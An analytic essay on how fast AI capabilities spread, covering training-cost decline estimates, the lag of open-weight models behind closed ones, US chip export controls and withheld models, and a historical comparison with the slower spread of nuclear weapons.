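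Suppose a capability costs C dollars when somebody first trains a model that has it, and the cost then falls by a factor g every year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. An actor with a budget of B dollars can afford the capability when C/gᵗ has come down to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years. If C is $100 million and B is $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. At g = 3 this takes about 4.2 years.

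The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so at g = 6 each tenfold cut adds 1.3 years. An actor with $10 million waits 1.3 years, one with $1 million waits 2.6, and one with $100,000 waits 3.9.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives about 3, the lowest of the usual figures, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two much higher figures, 16 and 60.

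These are all estimates of how fast the required amount of computing falls, but computing also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar doubles roughly every two years, which multiplies g by about 1.4. The last column below includes this factor.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Estimate | Wait at constant chip prices | Wait if chips also improve |
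|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

The formula counts only the cost of the final training run, but a newcomer also has to pay staff and will probably waste money on failed runs. The formula also assumes that the newcomer learns about every improvement, which is less likely now that developers keep their methods secret. So a small group working alone would probably have to wait longer than the formula suggests.

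### Why the estimates differ so much

The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since improved their models greatly in the later stages of training, so 3 is probably too low for training as a whole.

The 2025 paper starts from test results. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

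capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the training computation in FLOP, k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They put Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about 6.

The weak point of this estimate is k, the factor by which the required computing falls each year. Measuring it requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way, and Ho and colleagues had only twelve suitable ones, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations implied a four- or fivefold fall each year, and the third implied a twentyfold fall. Their full range for k is 1 to 50. At 50, the actor with $1 million waits 1.2 years, and at 1 it never gets the capability because the cost doesn't fall.

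MIRI's method is more direct. For each of about a dozen score levels on an index of AI ability, the author found the models that had reached that level with less computing than any before them, and measured how fast the minimum fell. At the median level, it fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted mean of the slopes, using weights the author chose, gave a factor of 60. Some of the individual slopes are hard to believe, such as one level at which the required computing appeared to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year.

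A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had used unusually large amounts of computing for their capabilities, which made later models look efficient by comparison. When the author removed both, the estimate fell from 60× to 44× per year, while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim that these two models explained the result, but had other objections. Newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests. Many also reason for longer before answering, which reduces the computing needed for training but increases the computing needed for each use. The author's best guess is 20× per year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×. For the actor with $1 million, that range means a wait of about ten months to six and a half years.

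The two estimates also measure different things. MIRI's author asked how few resources somebody needs to reach a level that others have already reached, and included distilled models because a follower can get there by distilling an existing model. Ho and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to measure how much the algorithms themselves had improved. MIRI's number is therefore more relevant to diffusion, but part of it reflects help from the leaders, and it would presumably fall if they managed to prevent distillation.

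Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data and much less from new algorithms. If so, a follower who cannot get the data may gain little from knowing the methods.

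### Spread without catching up

When training becomes more efficient, a small developer can afford a capability it couldn't before. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same improvement lets every developer get a better model for the money it already spends, which they call the *performance effect*. Leading developers can therefore stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

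If a leader spends $100 million a year on training, a follower spends $1 million, and the cost of training a given model falls sixfold each year (g = 6), the follower can train what the leader had at the start after 2.6 years. By then, the leader's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The follower is still 2.6 years behind and still has a hundredth of the leader's computing.

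Leaders have also been raising their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, roughly twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If the leader in the example doubles its spending, a capability it reaches a year later will cost $200 million at first, and the follower will wait almost three years for it. The follower still gets every capability eventually, but waits longer for each one.

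The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more computing power has almost nothing left to gain. Some dangerous capabilities may also have a ceiling. A model that can already help somebody do a certain kind of damage is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere.

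AI can spread quickly without the leaders losing their lead. People who worry about misuse care mostly about when a fixed capability reaches a dangerous user, while governments that worry about rivals care mostly about the gap between the leaders and those behind them. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of AI ability, only 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

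### How far behind open-weight models are

The easiest catch-up lag to measure is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured it for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores by the method of Ho and colleagues. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

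That test is lenient, because an open model can pass it while scoring somewhat lower than its closed counterpart. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

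AISI tested only cyber capabilities and published its results in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also asked the models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

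CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 as well, so four measurements exist for one model:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

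The results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro differ even more. AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A difference of two or three months means little when the studies use different tests.

Later measurements fall within the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6-7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's cyber index. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

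These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly between its two studies. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank, but Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range. The shortening of the lag is clearer over a longer period. On the machine-learning tasks mentioned earlier, it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. Since then, the best open models have usually been three to eight months behind.

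Improved efficiency alone does not seem to explain such short lags. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after it. Efficiency alone could account for this only if the required computing fell about 170-fold a year, much faster than even MIRI's higher figure. Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed. Still, the comparison suggests that followers benefit considerably from copying and distillation.

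### What the lag does not measure

A developer can train a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at other work. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public benchmarks underestimate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Edwards and Emberson also warn that open models tend to do worse on private tests. If the same factor applied to their estimate of a four-month lag, the actual lag would be nearly eight months.

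These lags also start from the day a closed model becomes public. Developers sometimes have a model for months before then, or, like Anthropic with Mythos 5, give it only to selected users at first. In those cases, the developer's real lead is longer than the measured one, and defenders who couldn't use the model either may have less warning time.

The average lag hides large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers to ordinary questions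 may gain general skill but learn little about a specialised subject that few of the questions cover. AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match the big jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A lag in months also doesn't measure running costs, which are often lower for open models. AISI's long attack simulation cost roughly $85 per run with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user who can afford many attempts may get more out of a weaker, cheaper model.

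### Having a model and using it well

A country or company can have a technology for a long time without getting much from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies reorganised more around them and overtook the British. By his account, nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so a state that has built a bomb already has most of the benefit.

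Jeffrey Ding made a related argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, become useful in almost every industry, but only after decades of adjustment. Ding argues that the countries that gain most from such a technology are those that spread it widely, whether or not they invented it. He attributes America's rise in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries largely to its broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, at a time when Germany was stronger in much of advanced science.

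If AI is like electricity, a government that obtains a frontier model still has to train people, collect data and change how its offices and factories work. A rival's copy of the weights would then be worth much less than the benchmarks suggest. DeepSeek's R1 may be an example. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received. This is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider good enough for many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

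RedMonk also thinks that what matters to businesses is whether a model is good enough, and that open models passed this point between April and July 2026. Once a model is good enough, companies can adopt it quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Chinese models went from 4.5 per cent of companies' use in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to figures RedMonk cites. But OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so other companies have probably moved more slowly.

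The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because an AI agent can do some of the work of putting itself to use, while an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. In AISI's simulation, the models planned and carried out many steps of an attack without human help, which used to require a skilled team. The simulated network had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end, so a skilled team would still have an advantage against a well-protected company. But slow adoption offers less protection against a few people who want to attack a poorly defended computer than against a government that wants to modernise its army.

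## What government and company policy has done to the spread of AI

The policy claim is that no feasible policy changes the pace of AI by much. This is partly a claim about history, because governments and companies have been trying for several years to control who gets advanced AI. A policy has had an effect if it changed when a capability arrived, who got it, or what form it took, such as a monitored service instead of downloadable weights.

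The effects of these policies can only be judged against what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. If a Chinese company releases a strong model, American chip controls may still have had an effect, because the company might have released it sooner with more chips. Chinese developers trailed before the controls existed, so a gap doesn't show that the controls worked. In August 2022, two months before the first controls, researchers at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, which they reported to be better than GPT-3, a model then more than two years old.

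### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first rules on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The rules required sellers to get a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China or to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse a licence to supply a factory if it was Chinese-owned. BIS said the rules were meant to address military uses and human rights abuses. It did not list slowing down commercial chatbots as a reason, although one official mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

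The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data with other chips quickly. Nvidia therefore made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. It sold them legally for about a year, until BIS ended the sales with the rules it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it suits running a finished model better than training one.

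The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before it left office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also controlled the weights of certain models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 in April, allowed them again in July, and then arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue.

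On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and the H20 about 2,400. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. China may receive no more than half as many chips of a given model as American customers do. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology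 ecosystem".

He gave this reason in a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he also pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries to mainland China were still negligible in July 2026. The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and they needed both American export licences and Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

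Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. The US government never approved sales of Blackwell, the next generation of chips after the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

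Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

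In November 2026, BIS reversed that position in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for American companies, and it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule. It came into force on 19 November, but data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so any effect on Chinese models will come in 2027 at the earliest.

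### How short of chips Chinese developers are

Several Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its being trained with less computing power than the leading closed models. A month later, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could put far more into research. These developers had an obvious reason to blame supply for trailing, but they were also admitting a weakness to customers and investors.

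Measurements of computing power suggest the same thing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey by Konstantin Pilz and others, found that about 75 per cent of the computing performance it counted was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing, and Chinese owners disclose little about their systems. The fivefold gap also doesn't show how much effect the controls had, because American companies had more money to spend.

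Smuggling has weakened the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. If the middle estimate and Omdia's figure are about right, smugglers brought less than a third as many chips into China as Microsoft bought.

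Chinese factories have only partly filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By August 2026, James was writing that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. This doesn't show that the shortage was over, because with almost no foreign chips in the market, domestic producers could hold most of it even with low output.

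Huang and other critics argue that the controls backfired by pushing China to develop its own chips. The controls have surely given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. But Beijing already wanted independence from foreign chips, and had set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. Beijing also caused part of the 2026 shortage itself by limiting H200 imports to protect domestic chipmakers.

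Despite the chip shortage, Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, usually only months behind the best closed ones. The controls did not keep China from having capable models. They may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, since a company without enough chips to serve many customers gives up less by letting others run its models. This link is speculative, because DeepSeek's founder has also defended openness on principle and China's government encourages it.

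### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek published V3, the model it later trained further to make R1, in December 2024. V3's technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. These numbers are plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to average about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is well within an H800's capability.

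On one reading, DeepSeek proved that the export controls had failed. A company that could not buy the best chips came within months of OpenAI for several million dollars, perhaps because scarcity forced its engineers to be careful with the chips they had. They set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage communication between chips, which overcame much of the handicap the 2022 rule had imposed on the H800.

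On the other reading, V3 reflects a loophole in the first rule. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek trained its model on chips the rule had let through. The $5.6 million also leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. His company sells competing models and he wants tighter controls, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. American developers can also copy DeepSeek's cost-saving methods and apply them to many more chips.

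Later events fit the second reading somewhat better. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The company had not caught up, though some people expected it to after R1. Anyone who predicted that the controls would put Chinese developers years behind was also wrong.

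Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s, roughly the threshold, and repeat V3's training in about five months without the data centre needing a licence. Frontier models now take far more computing to train than V3 did.

### Models that companies held back

Companies can also restrict their own models. In an early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It released smaller versions first and the full one in November. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, had already published their own copy in August. OpenAI's restriction therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months, at a time when few people were trying to reproduce it.

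Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen large technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In June, it also released the model's successor, Mythos 5, to a limited group first.

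The restriction determined who had Mythos Preview, but a comparable capability soon appeared elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, with safeguards, to far more people, and AISI counted both models as part of that spring's jump in cyber ability. The head start over a rival company was therefore a matter of weeks. The lead over open-weight models was longer, since Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models at cyber tasks when it appeared in July. Defenders can do a lot in a few months. Mozilla, for example, said it fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in one version of its Firefox browser.

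OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cyber risk. It began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities. Ordinary customers could therefore use almost all of the model's other abilities, while the dangerous cyber abilities spread more slowly. This works only as long as users can't get around the refusals and nobody steals the weights. Open-weight models have recently been six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, so three months is too short to tell how long Astra's restriction will matter.

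### Governments that speed AI up

In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm (2023) dispute the common account that AI has run ahead while governments struggle to catch up. They argue that governments cultivated the technology themselves, citing Canada's national AI strategy, British tax breaks, and $140 million from the US National Science Foundation for seven research institutes. These examples show what governments wanted, but not how much sooner AI arrived as a result. The $140 million is not much more than the reported cost of training GPT-4.

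Earlier research funding is better evidence. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, supported Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who worked on neural networks, when few companies or other funders were interested. In 2012, Hinton and two students won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network, and large companies began hiring people in the field and investing heavily. Somebody else would probably have shown the same thing eventually, but the hardware and data were only just becoming good enough, and without researchers already at work it could easily have taken some years longer.

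Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so governments have more influence by providing what money can't quickly buy than by providing funding. A data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and connecting it to the grid can take years. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for them. That month the Pentagon also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts are small compared with what the companies raise from investors, so faster permits probably matter more, although nobody has shown how many months they save.

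Chinese local governments have subsidised electricity to offset the American controls. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips, which need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Any delay in Chinese models is therefore what remains after Beijing and the provinces have spent money to reduce it.

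### How much delay the chip controls bought

The earlier formula for waiting times gives a rough idea of the delay. If controls divide a developer's computing by r, the developer has to wait an extra

ln(r) / ln(g)

years, where g is again the yearly fall in the computing needed. The table shows the result for a developer that loses half its computing and for one that loses four-fifths. The second case treats the whole fivefold gap between the United States and China in 2025 as the work of the controls, which is certainly too much.

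| Yearly fall in computing needed | Extra wait with half the computing | Extra wait with a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 5 months |

CAISI measured a lag of six to eight months for leading Chinese models, which sets a limit on these figures. Unless Chinese developers would have overtaken American ones without the controls, the controls caused at most that lag, and some of it would have existed anyway. Developers who are short of chips can also distil American models, which makes the actual delay shorter than the formula suggests. A reasonable guess is therefore that the chip controls have caused a delay of a few months so far. The Diffusion Rule added no detectable delay, since BIS never enforced it.

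The few months gained through chip controls are similar to what OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2, which cost far less and needed no government help. But chip controls also limit what a developer can do with a model after obtaining it. A country with a fifth as many chips as another can run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, and that disadvantage lasts as long as the shortage does.

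## Why fewer states built nuclear weapons than was forecast

Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than AI. Most of the countries that American officials in 1963 thought might build nuclear weapons never did, and few experts at the time expected that.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 1960 Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. France had tested its first bomb the month before. But Canada was already an exception. It had worked on the wartime bomb project and had run a plutonium-producing reactor since 1947, but had not built a weapon. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts and found Healey's pessimism typical of the years up to 1964. Most secret and academic studies from that period treated further spread as inevitable,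 and the most pessimistic seldom distinguished between being able to build a bomb and wanting one.

In a February 1963 memorandum, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years. A month later Kennedy warned the public that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's forecast to McNamara's memorandum. In 1975, a year after India exploded its first nuclear device, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) named ten countries that had the potential and the incentives to develop one.

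| Forecast | States named or expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel by 1973 | China and Israel had weapons by 1973; India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built its first around 1980 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 states by the 1970s | Six to eight at the end of the decade, depending on how one counts India and South Africa |
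| CIA, 1975 | Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain | Pakistan and South Africa built weapons |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Neither McNamara nor the CIA had named North Korea. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 states that at least explored the option, of which 17 started a weapons programme and 10 built weapons. About two-thirds of the states that considered the bomb therefore stopped before they had one. The ten that built weapons are today's nine and South Africa, which dismantled its warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory.

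McNamara also estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted to. Some of his estimates, as reproduced by Lavoy, appear here beside the outcomes.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built one by about 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
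| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Never built one |

The full table covers 18 countries that had not yet tested a weapon. McNamara thought only four of them, China, Israel, Egypt and West Germany, had at least moderate motivation, and two of those four built the bomb. Of the other fourteen, only India did, after China's test gave it the motive McNamara had expected. His guesses about motives were therefore a better guide to which countries would build the bomb than his estimates of ability. Egypt wanted a bomb, but the Soviet Union and China both refused its requests for nuclear arms.

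Forecasters overestimated how many states would build nuclear weapons, but they also failed to anticipate when some states would test them. American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, and repeated this in a report five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. It also failed to detect that India was about to test a bomb in 1974, which led to an official post-mortem, according to the National Security Archive (2008).

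Some of these forecasts were warnings, and a warning can help prevent what it describes. McNamara's memorandum compared how far nuclear weapons would spread with and without the test ban that Kennedy was trying to negotiate. Lavoy believes that preventing proliferation became a top American priority under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, and that proliferation slowed considerably as a result. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, doubts that governments ever made preventing it an overriding aim. If so, the low number of nuclear states probably owes more to the choices of the states that abstained than to efforts to stop them.

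Forecasts remained pessimistic after the evidence had stopped supporting them. A 1982 American estimate still treated proliferation as a matter "more of when rather than if". Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts and policymakers shared a view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that limited the changes they could imagine.

### How widely the knowledge spread

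The design of the bomb leaked early, so secrecy does not explain why so few states built nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs worked as a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Even with the design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium.

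By the 1960s a country could get a bomb design without spies. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the *Nth Country Experiment*, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought credible, with explosive power similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

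Governments spread civilian nuclear technology on purpose. The United States supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists under Atoms for Peace, the programme that followed Eisenhower's 1953 speech. Canada gave India a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to start weapons programmes.

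The A.Q. Khan network later sold Iran, North Korea and Libya centrifuge technology for enriching uranium, until American and British investigators exposed the network in 2003 and 2004. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he led the country's enrichment programme.

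Many countries could now build a bomb if they decided to. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the charity Longview Philanthropy, wrote in Asterisk that about two dozen keep some degree of this ability, called nuclear latency, as a hedge. Japan, for example, has an enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium. A country with latency can be quite close to a weapon, because enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

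### What a design leaves out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that documents transfer only part of what bomb builders know. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and by working with others who have it. American designers told them how much they relied on judgement when computer predictions and test results disagreed. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that several later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, although everyone by then knew that a bomb was possible. Britain took until 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

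The Nth Country Experiment does not contradict them, because the young physicists built nothing. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced Livermore staff told them what the result would have been. A real newcomer would have to do the experiments, shape the metal and find out why things went wrong. Libya, by contrast, bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network but had too few people who could use them. It had enriched no significant amount of uranium when it gave up the programme in 2003.

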